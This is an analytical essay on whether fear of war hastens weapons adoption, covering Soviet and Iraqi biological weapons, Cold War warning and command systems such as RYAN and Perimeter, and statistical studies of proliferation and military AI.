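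Fear of war still affected the programme's design. The Soviet Union kept in reserve seven or eight factories that could begin mass production if its leaders expected a major war with the United States. But its weapons could not reach any part of the American mainland except Alaska, so Leitenberg concluded that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

The programme also continued when fear declined, although a programme that depended on fear of the West should have been among the first to end. By November 1986, Soviet leaders were discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpile but keep everything else. After a senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though he was making large cuts in other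 weapons. Soviet military officials lied to him about it, and he was politically weak by then.

By 1990 the American and British governments knew that the Soviet Union had built a huge illegal arsenal of biological weapons. They strengthened their defences and demanded inspections, but the discovery did not frighten them into making such weapons again.

### Iraq in 1990

Iraq is the clearest case of a government hurrying because it expected a war. The Iraq Survey Group (Duelfer, 2004), an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, traced the programme to earlier work by the Iraqi Intelligence Service. Iraq made most of its progress during the war with Iran, which ended in August 1988. United Nations inspectors (2005) called the research successful but hurried, and were struck by how fast Iraq built its main factory, Al Hakam, between March and December 1988. The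 Iraqis still took some account of safety, choosing a remote desert site because their existing laboratory was too close to Baghdad.

On 2 August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States began to gather in Saudi Arabia. The Iraqi government ordered its scientists to turn the biological agents they had into usable weapons. It took over a factory that made animal vaccines, and that December its technicians filled bombs and missile warheads. Iraq later declared about 160 bombs and 25 warheads. In January 1991, about five months after the invasion, it moved them to airfields and hiding places.

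In the same months Saddam Hussein's government ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb, using uranium from research reactors that were under international safeguards. It was still far from producing one when the war began. Both projects had the same ruler, enemy and fear behind them, but the biological weapons were nearly ready and the nuclear one was not. Fear therefore shortened the last stage of the biological programme but could not make up for the work missing from the nuclear one.

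Haste also affected quality, and UN inspectors doubted that the warheads would have worked well. Iraq's leaders expected an attack within weeks and had nothing to gain by waiting, so Michael Horowitz's argument that commanders wait for reliable weapons does not fit this case. The Iraq Survey Group reported that in December 1990 one Iraqi scientist told another that Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, wanted work on "more dangerous" viruses. The group thought that Iraq intended to develop weapons from such viruses, but its evidence was fragmentary and it could not be certain.

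Iraq's case supports the claim that fear speeds up deployment, since the orders to deploy came after the threat appeared and before the fighting with the coalition started. However, Iraq had created the danger by invading Kuwait, so it is hardly an example of a peaceful state drawn into an arms race.

### Why suspicion is so hard to settle

A weapon can only deter an enemy who knows about it. The Soviet government denied having biological weapons, so it could not threaten to retaliate with them. Coalition governments suspected that Iraq had some, but the United States vaccinated about 150,000 soldiers against anthrax and attacked anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention makes deterrence harder, because a member that announced an arsenal would be admitting that it had broken the treaty. A member that secretly keeps biological weapons must therefore want them for a purpose other than deterrence,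 such as use in a major war, or it may have officials who will not give them up.

Because of the secrecy, other countries may also arm against a threat that doesn't exist. The Convention allows members to keep germs and toxins for protective and peaceful purposes, in quantities that these purposes justify. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on what its owners intend, which makes Jervis's problem of telling defence from attack a legal problem too.

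In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and a small plant to test whether terrorists could make germ weapons with equipment that anyone could buy. Officials said they wanted to learn what an enemy could do and that the plant had made only harmless material, but other governments could not check these claims. If American inspectors had found the same things in Russia, the United States would probably have accused Russia of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

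The Convention has no inspectors. According to Leitenberg, the British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. From the mid-1990s, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added laboratory visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets.

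Russia and the United States had their best chance to settle their suspicions of each other in September 1992, when they and Britain agreed to allow visits to each other's sites. Russian negotiators resisted visits to military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programmes, which converted former Biopreparat institutes to civilian work, were more successful because foreigners who visited the institutes could see what the staff were doing. But when Leitenberg testified, the three main laboratories of Russia's defence ministry were still closed to outsiders.

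Inspectors have struggled to verify disarmament even in a defeated country. After the 1991 war Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons, and it did not admit having produced them until 1995. It kept changing its account of how many missile warheads it had made for chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, UN inspectors verified the destruction of 73 to 75 of these warheads but had evidence that there had been at least 100. Governments that remembered these lies found it easy to believe in 2002 that Iraq still had biological weapons, some of them made in mobile factories. The Iraq Survey Group found no such factories and concluded that the trailers suspected of being factories were almost certainly for filling weather balloons.

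American intelligence had made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, underestimating its programme for years. Secrecy also distorts any statistics on biological programmes, because researchers can count only the ones they know about or suspect.

### Why possession rarely led to use

Japan is the only state known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war, and it used them against China, which could not retaliate in kind. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union are not known to have used theirs in war. Iraq did not use its biological bombs and warheads either, although it was losing the Gulf War. The Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure* explains that the CIA began a broad review of the intelligence in 1995 because many veterans of that war were ill. No inquiry has found that Iraq attacked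 them with germs.

One reason commanders seldom used biological weapons is that they had better ones. Disease works slowly, depends on conditions that nobody controls and may spread to the attacker's own side, so it is of little use to an army that has to take a town within days. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began to hit London, Churchill asked his planners to consider using gas. They also considered germs, but reported that Britain could not mount a sustained biological attack before the middle of 1945, by which time the war in Europe had ended.

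Fear of retaliation also helps to explain restraint. In January 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had authority to use these weapons if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. If this is true, Iraq saw its arsenal as a last resort, and the coalition stopped before the regime faced that choice. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas and germs in war, may also have encouraged restraint, though Iraq had joined it and still used gas against Iran.

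In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. Soviet biological weapons probably killed more Soviet citizens through this leak than they ever killed foreigners, which fits Danzig and Clare's worry about accidents.

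### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

The United States regularly publishes judgements about which countries are breaking the Convention. The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the department accused North Korea of having a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and said the country had been capable of making biological weapons since at least the 1960s. Since 2021 the department has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme in breach of the Convention. Russia and North Korea deny the charges, and the public versions of these reports contain little of the evidence behind them.

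The Soviet programme and the closed laboratories make the accusation against Russia plausible. In 2012 Vladimir Putin also listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop, and Leitenberg said that Putin never withdrew or clarified the remark. This does not establish what the laboratories do now. There is also no good public evidence of whether Russia has expanded their work since 2022, which is the most important question for studying the effect of rising tension.

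Official claims about AI have even less evidence behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the United States had accused China's military of using AI in research on germs and toxins with possible military uses. China says it complies with the Convention. Scientists in many countries now use AI in biology, so even if the accusation is accurate, it does not prove that China has a weapons programme or show how much AI would speed one up. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI in a system to verify compliance with the Convention.

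After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was paying for biological weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States did fund work there through a public programme. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*, the programme grew out of efforts to secure dangerous germs after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the State Department had described it publicly in 2020. Russia requested a formal consultation under the Convention in 2022, which ended without agreement. When it asked the UN Security Council for an investigation that November, only China voted with it.

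The dispute returned in 2026. In May a spokeswoman for Russia's Investigative Committee alleged that the Pentagon had financed biological weapons with help from Ukraine's health ministry, as reported in The Indian Express's *Russia claims evidence of US-funded bioweapons work in Ukraine*. On 12 June Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said she had evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, in her office's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). But Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found that the documents she released mentioned neither the 120 laboratories nor American funding.

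A week later Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's biological defence troops, said that Gabbard's statement confirmed what Russia had been saying. According to *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, his main argument was that the germs in Ukrainian laboratories did not match the country's current health problems and must therefore be for weapons. This does not follow, because public health and veterinary laboratories keep rare and dangerous germs to prepare for serious outbreaks, and some of those he named, such as the bacteria that cause tularemia and brucellosis, occur naturally in the region. The same reasoning would make almost any country with a biodefence laboratory guilty of developing weapons. Ukraine rejected the allegations and said that the 2022 consultation had found nothing to support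 them, according to Censor.NET's *Foreign Ministry has dismissed latest allegations regarding "biolaboratories" in Ukraine* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether Russian leaders believe what they say about the laboratories in Ukraine. From 1949 the Soviet Union repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and Leitenberg judged all of these accusations fabrications. Russia also used the laboratories to help justify the invasion. Public accusations are therefore poor evidence of fear. But they could create fear, because Russian officers and scientists who hear them for years may come to think their country needs biological weapons of its own.

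### Talks on verification

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been trying again to strengthen it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions between March 2023 and December 2025. In February 2026 delegates discussed draft paragraphs on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' independent record, *The BWC Working Group* (2026). After they met again in August, David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but were still far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology. Some states want easier access for peaceful research, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers.

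UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's last five negotiating days as 7 to 11 December 2026. The group is then due to report to a conference of the Convention's members in 2027. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and the states that accuse each other of cheating all take part. The two new bodies that members have come closest to creating would review scientific advances and organise international assistance, but neither would have the power to inspect a laboratory.

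## Automated warning and command in the Cold War

Governments that cannot inspect a rival's weapons still have to judge whether it is about to use them. During the Cold War, missiles cut the time for that judgement from hours to minutes, and both superpowers automated part of it. The machines they used are the closest historical precedent for military AI adopted under fear of war, although, unlike most modern AI, none of them learned from data.

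### SAGE

In 1949 American air defence depended on people who watched radar screens, telephoned what they saw to a control room and marked it on a map. A large raid by fast bombers would have overwhelmed them. The first Soviet atomic test that August made this weakness much more dangerous, and within months the US Air Force asked a committee of scientists for a solution. The committee, led by George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed connecting the radars to digital computers. The air force called the network SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and its first control centre began work in 1958.

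Each radar sent its readings by telephone line to a control centre, where a computer combined them into a picture of the aircraft in the area. An officer pointed a light-sensitive "gun" at a dot on the screen to learn more about it, then decided whether the aircraft was hostile and which weapon to send. The computer worked out the course to the target and could steer some fighters and missiles towards it by radio. People still decided whether to attack, but they relied on a picture they could not have put together by hand.

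MIT began work on a fast computer, Whirlwind, in the mid-1940s, before the Soviet test, originally as a flight simulator for the navy. The navy was losing patience with its cost when fear of Soviet bombers brought the project a new sponsor, which may have saved it. IBM manufactured the SAGE computers and later used the experience to build an airline reservation system. In the 1950s air defence paid for advances that companies later used, whereas armed forces now adapt much of their AI from commercial products.

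Fear of Soviet bombers probably brought computers into air defence years early, but the SAGE network was not complete until the early 1960s. By then the Soviet Union had built far fewer long-range bombers than American intelligence had predicted, and SAGE could not track the missiles that had caused the missile gap scare.

### Operation RYAN

Many Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. It was the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history, according to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*. Officers abroad were to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike, and a computer was to help analysts weigh them together.

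The KGB's list eventually had 292 signs. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes some of them, including unusually full car parks at the White House, blood donation drives, the removal of museum collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these have innocent explanations. If each sign had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, the KGB would see about six a month even when no attack was being prepared. If officers told to be vigilant also reported doubtful cases, doubling that rate, it would see about twelve.

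Moscow's demand for signs did have some effect of this kind. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. His own station ignored the instructions until it realised Moscow was serious, then sent reports that he thought might have added to the alarm, according to a memorandum reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*. Analysts in Moscow could easily have mistaken such reports for independent confirmation of their fears.

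Some KGB officers understood the problem. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf (1984), recorded that a visiting KGB general, Shapkin, warned against being misled by a large number of signs. Shapkin also said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might need few visible preparations. He wanted the list of warning signs to include only steps that an attacker could not avoid. If one of those steps has not happened, no attack is coming, however many other signs officers report. The KGB also kept the list from its officers abroad, partly so that they would not send back stock answers.

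The KGB apparently also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 review of the period. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 per cent of American power. The KGB took a low figure as a warning, because Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. The figure was less exact than it looks, because it depended on weights that the designers had chosen.

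According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the board thought the Soviets had been "highly dependent" on this model. Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. That October the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been taken, and the list of signs was not final until 1986. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) also concludes that RYAN was not yet operational. The comparison of national strength may have been further along than the warning system. But Miles relies on documents from the people building RYAN, while the board's details about the computer probably came from Gordievsky, who was not one of them. Any false warnings in 1983 are more likely to have come from the officers than from the computer.

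### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, and according to Miles the General Staff accepted this at once. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* gives a more dramatic version, in which Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors and averted a panicked retaliation. Reporting the alarm as real would have made war more likely but not certain, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack.

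The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rockets. They had been in service for only about a year, and Petrov later said that the system went into use before it was ready. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only the five missiles on his screen, a judgment the software could not make.

Tension can make an alarm much harder to dismiss. Suppose that a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 300 and never misses a real attack. If an officer thinks the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises his estimate to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same system has about a 23 per cent chance of being real.

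Leaders also have to consider how much harm each mistake would do. Let W be the harm from starting a war by mistake, and L the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Firing at once is better only if the probability of a real attack is above W/(W + L). If the two harms are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. If leaders fear that the first missiles will destroy their means of retaliation, L rises and the threshold falls. This fear was growing in the Soviet Union in 1983, because the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials said these could reach Moscow.

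Soviet officers had made the opposite mistake on 1 September, when a fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of KGB foreign intelligence said privately that everything had pointed to a spy plane. People made both decisions, so keeping people in charge does not guarantee careful decisions. The disaster led to some restraint. In November the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political committee, decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border.

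### Able Archer

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly command exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet air force units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. He later learned from Gordievsky's reports that KGB analysts had expected a real attack to begin from the same level of readiness that NATO was rehearsing.

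The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and that American analysts had been too quick to dismiss Soviet fear as propaganda. The board had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but it interviewed only American and British people.

Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and reached the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear communications believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, though Jones and colleagues report that most Soviet flights remained suspended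 until the 10th. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters.

Miles has the better evidence about Soviet leaders, although the KGB's archives remain closed. The board's evidence that some air units prepared to fight is also good, but commanders can order such precautions even when their government doesn't expect a war. Miles is less convincing about Petrov. He argues that the General Staff would not have dismissed the alarm so quickly if it had expected an attack. But the generals may have distrusted a new satellite system, and Miles writes in a footnote that the episode shows limited confidence in Soviet technology.

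Soviet leaders could speed up their weapons programmes without expecting an imminent attack. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the US National Security Council staff, wrote that they were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years but not overly nervous about an immediate war. Miles's documents show a similar worry. According to the board, Soviet purchases of military equipment rose by 5 to 10 per cent in 1983, and some factories switched from tractors to tanks. American intelligence officials who replied to Perroots in 1989 suggested that threat inflation may have contributed. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, may have promised the armed forces more resources in return for their support, and the KGB's warnings would have helped him win it.

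### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to a Kirkus Reviews review of Hoffman's book, Soviet planners considered letting computers run the whole retaliation because they worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built in the mid-1980s, left the final decision to a person.

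Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quote a magazine account of how the Soviet doomsday system worked.

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on.
2. Perimeter monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected an explosion, it checked its communication links to the General Staff. If these still worked and there were no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down.
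4. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If that person decided to retaliate, rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The officer in the bunker had less room for judgement than Petrov. He could refuse to retaliate, but he probably had little way to check whether the sensors were right. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) that he could not say whether he would have launched. Thompson suspected that most officers would, because they would be alone with a checklist and evidence that their country had been destroyed.

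According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran said Perimeter was also meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful alarm. Suppose L, the harm from waiting, was at first equal to W, making the threshold for firing 50 per cent. If Perimeter cut L to a tenth of W, the threshold would rise to about 91 per cent. Automation adopted out of fear may therefore have made leaders less tempted to fire first.

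The claim is plausible, but it comes from men who worked on such systems and spoke about them decades later. There is no public evidence that Perimeter ever led a Soviet leader to wait. Because the system was secret, it could not deter the United States, and a US president might still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Once an official had switched it on, a nuclear accident that also cut communications could have left a junior officer to decide whether to launch when nobody had attacked.

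The United States responded to the same fear by relying on people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a general or admiral in the air at all times, ready to take command of the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. British prime ministers write letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Fear of decapitation explains why all three countries wanted a backup, but not why the Soviet Union automated so much of its own. Soviet leaders may have been less willing to give officers authority over nuclear forces in advance.

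### From written rules to learned ones

A learned system works out its own rules from examples, whereas people wrote the rules for SAGE and Perimeter and chose the weights in the KGB's model. A learned system that summarised intelligence would still have RYAN's main problem, because it would depend on the reports that officers send. It could read far more of them than the KGB's analysts could, but if the officers were all answering the same request from anxious superiors, more reports would only make the evidence of a coming attack look stronger. A clear, confidently worded summary could also hide how weak the reports were.

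AI could also have the same effect as Perimeter on the pressure to fire first, depending on how it was used. AI that kept a country's communications working after an attack would make it safer for that country to wait, while AI that helped it find a rival's missiles or leaders would make waiting more dangerous for the rival. Several nuclear powers now promise to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter would have met that standard, even though its officer had little information beyond what the system gave him.

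Faults in the older systems were easier to trace than those in a machine-learning system would be. In June 1980 American warning computers twice showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, and engineers traced the error to one faulty chip. Programmers corrected the Soviet satellite software after Petrov's false alarm. A machine-learning system may have no single part or rule to correct, and retraining it to fix one error can cause others. Because real attacks are so rare, its designers would have to train it partly on simulations that contain their own guesses about the enemy. It might still do better than the Soviet satellites at telling sunlight from rocket flames, because satellites can collect many images of both.

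SAGE took more than a decade to complete, so critics had time to notice that the threat had changed. By contrast, armed forces can add AI to existing equipment with a software update, so they could put a system into service during a brief scare, before anyone had checked whether the fear was justified.

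## Statistical studies of threat, arming and adoption

Most of the programmes described so far belonged to a few powerful countries, and most produced a working weapon. To compare these countries with the many that built no such weapons, researchers need a numerical measure of how threatened each country was.

### Measuring tension

Researchers usually measure the threat a country faces by counting its past clashes with other states. The Correlates of War project, a US collection of conflict data, lists the occasions since 1816 when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, which are known as militarised interstate disputes. Many researchers treat two countries as enduring rivals if they have had at least six such disputes within 20 years. But a country that fears a rising neighbour scores zero on this measure if the two have never clashed. A country whose army deters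 every challenger also scores zero, which makes heavy arming appear to go with low threat.

The political scientist William R. Thompson used diplomatic histories instead. He counted two states as rivals if their leaders saw each other as competitors, threats and enemies, which is closer to the shared worry in O'Neill's definition of tension. However, historians write more about rivalries that ended in war, so his list may omit rivals that feared war but never fought one.

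Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, estimated the probability that each pair of countries would have a fatal dispute in a given year, using factors such as distance, relative power, trade and type of government. They then combined these probabilities into one figure for each country. A country can score high without having had a recent clash. But leaders may be much more afraid than these estimates would suggest, as American leaders were during the missile gap.

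Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, measured fear through newspaper coverage. Their monthly index tracks the share of articles that mention wars, terrorism or international tension, scaled so that the long-run average is 100. It uses ten American, British and Canadian papers from 1985 and three American ones from 1900. They also split the index into one series for threats and another for acts, such as the outbreak of a war. The threat series reached 377 during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not lead to war. It was subdued for most of the First World War, when the acts series was high.

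The correlation between the two series is 0.59, so researchers can use them to partly separate fear of war from war itself. The acts series also follows deaths in war much more closely than the threat series does. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, a 2026 finance paper, reports that investors' perceptions of risk have weaker and less stable links to acts than to threats.

The threat series is less suited to studying weapons because many of its articles are about weapons. The shares below come from Caldara and Iacoviello's figures for 1900 to 2019.

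| Subject of the articles | Share of the threat series | Peak month |
|---|---|---|
| Military build-ups, blockades and sanctions | 44% | October 1962, Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Threats of war | 25% | September 1938, German move into Czechoslovakia |
| Nuclear threats | 19% | August 1963, nuclear test ban |
| Threats to peace | 7% | April 1946, crisis over Iran |
| Terrorist threats | 5% | October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September |

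Articles on build-ups and nuclear threats make up 63 per cent of the series, and 71 per cent since 1960. Heavy newspaper coverage of a country's new missiles raises the index, so a researcher who used it to explain the missiles would partly be using arming to explain itself. The index has also counted news of restraint as threat. The nuclear articles peaked in the month when governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, presumably because reports about the treaty mentioned both nuclear tests and their dangers.

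Journalists can't report a fear that a government keeps secret, so these newspapers would have missed most of the alarm behind Operation RYAN. Caldara and Iacoviello also publish separate indexes for 44 countries, but they build them from the three American papers. The index for Japan therefore measures how dangerous Japan's situation looked from the United States. Caldara and Iacoviello acknowledge that their method may miss changes that unfold over several years, and many weapons programmes take that long.

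### Military spending

Nordhaus and colleagues studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that when a country's probability of a deadly dispute rose by one percentage point, its military spending rose by about 3 per cent. If the same relationship holds for larger changes, a country whose probability rose from 5 to 15 per cent would spend about a third more. They accounted for actual fighting, so the increase is not simply the cost of wars.

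The researchers also controlled for arms races, and doing so may hide part of the effect of fear on military spending. If fear makes one country arm and its rival responds, the first country's next increase is also a consequence of the original fear. A calculation that holds the rival's spending constant leaves this out. On the other hand, something the researchers didn't measure, such as an ambitious government, could raise both the danger and the spending, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

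The connection seems looser in American data. Caldara and Iacoviello compared their index with the economist Valerie Ramey's estimates of expected changes in US defence spending since 1900. On 16 occasions the expected change was worth more than 5 per cent of national output, and their index was above average on 15 of them. But the correlation over the whole period was only 0.29, so the index accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in Ramey's series. They also used the full index, which covers wars as well as the fear of them.

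In a study of the century or so before the First World War, von Hagen Jamar (2017) found that democracies invested in their armed forces in proportion to the foreign threat. Autocracies responded less to threats, which suggests that their armies also served other purposes. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this pattern, since it continued after relations with the West had improved. But there were few democracies in the period studied, and they differed from autocracies in many other ways.

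The link from threat to spending has stronger statistical support than any other part of Clare's argument. But higher spending may not speed up the development of new weapons, because a government that spends a third more on its military could use the whole increase for soldiers' pay, fuel and more shells of an existing type.

### Nuclear programmes

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a bomb into three steps: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They built a data set covering more than 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and used hazard models, which estimate a country's chance of taking a step in a given year if it has not already done so. Countries with enduring rivals or frequent disputes were more likely to move towards a bomb, as were richer countries and those without a great power's promise of protection.

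Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reached similar conclusions in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). They distinguished between having a nuclear weapons programme and having the weapons. Security concerns were associated with both. Technical capability also helped to explain which states started a programme, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which states acquired the weapons.

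In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested whether the causes proposed in this research still mattered when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether they helped predict cases he had left out. Only a minority offered a strong explanation of which countries sought the bomb, and even fewer improved the predictions. Bell concluded that the findings were more tentative than scholars usually thought.

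A cause can have a large effect and still be a poor predictor. Suppose that 30 of 150 countries face a serious threat, and that eight of the nine countries that build a bomb are among those 30. A threatened country is then about 32 times as likely to build one as a safe country. But 22 of the 30 build nothing, so a prediction that every threatened country would build a bomb would be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Predicting the date would be harder still, because over 50 years the chance that a threatened country acquires a bomb in any particular year is only about 0.5 per cent.

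Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, suggest why threat alone predicts so little. They argue that a state wants the bomb if it faces a grave threat and has no reliable ally. But it also needs the opportunity to build one, and an enemy strong enough to be frightening may be strong enough to attack the programme. Suppose that a grave threat raises a state's chance of trying to build a bomb from 5 to 40 per cent, but lowers an attempt's chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent. The threatened state would be eight times as likely to try but only twice as likely to get a bomb.

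Outside help also affects a state's opportunity to build nuclear weapons. In their introduction to a 2014 special issue of the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Gartzke and Kroenig describe research by Brown and Kaplow which found that the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes made proliferation more likely. These programmes support peaceful nuclear work, so their usefulness to a state that later wants a bomb does not depend on fear.

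### From correlation to cause

Singh and Way's data also show why a correlation between threat and nuclear programmes is hard to interpret. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor would count as a dispute that came before Iraq's secret bomb programme, but Iraq's own nuclear work had provoked the attack. Researchers usually try to avoid this problem by measuring threats in the years before a programme began, but this doesn't work if the programme began in secret before the start date in their data.

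The same leader can cause both disputes and weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found in *When Leaders Matter* (2015) that heads of government who had once been rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If such leaders also pick more fights with their neighbours, their countries will have more disputes and more nuclear programmes even if nobody in the government is particularly afraid. The effect of a promise of protection is just as hard to judge, since Washington has often reassured allies because it thought they might otherwise want a bomb.

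Because there are so few nuclear powers, every classification matters. In the example with 150 countries, suppose a second researcher decides that two of the eight threatened countries that built bombs were not under threat at the time, and replaces them in the threatened group with two countries that built none. Threatened countries would then be eight times as likely as other countries to build a bomb, instead of 32 times.

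The many later articles provide less confirmation than they appear to. Gartzke and Kroenig note that most contributors to their special issue used or improved the measures from Singh and Way and from Jo and Gartzke. If the original data give the wrong date for a programme, many later studies may repeat the error.

### Chemical and biological weapons

In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang asked whether countries seek chemical and biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. They found that states pursuing one kind of weapon of mass destruction also tended to pursue the others. But once a state had nuclear weapons, it became less interested in chemical and biological ones. This matches Nixon's reasoning when he gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear retaliation.

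Fear could explain why a state pursues all three kinds of weapon at once, since a frightened government may not want to rely on a single technology. But a ruler who wants every powerful weapon for prestige would do the same.

Secrecy also biases the data on these programmes, because intelligence agencies watch hostile countries more closely than friendly ones. Suppose that there are equal numbers of threatened and safe countries, and that ten of each have secret programmes. If foreign agencies discover nine programmes in the threatened countries and five in the safe ones, a researcher will conclude that threat makes a programme 80 per cent more likely, although it has no effect.

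### Drones and military AI

Drones are easier to count because governments buy them openly and fly them where others can see them. In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied which countries sought drones from the mid-1990s to about 2011. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to seek them than governments that mixed features of the two. Technical capacity helped determine which countries obtained the most advanced models.

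This evidence on drones is some of the most relevant statistical evidence for military AI, because drones were a new technology that dozens of countries adopted. But many of the drones were unarmed and remotely piloted, and many countries imported them. A threatened country can get a drone sooner by buying it from abroad, without speeding up its invention. Terrorism is also a different threat from war with another state.

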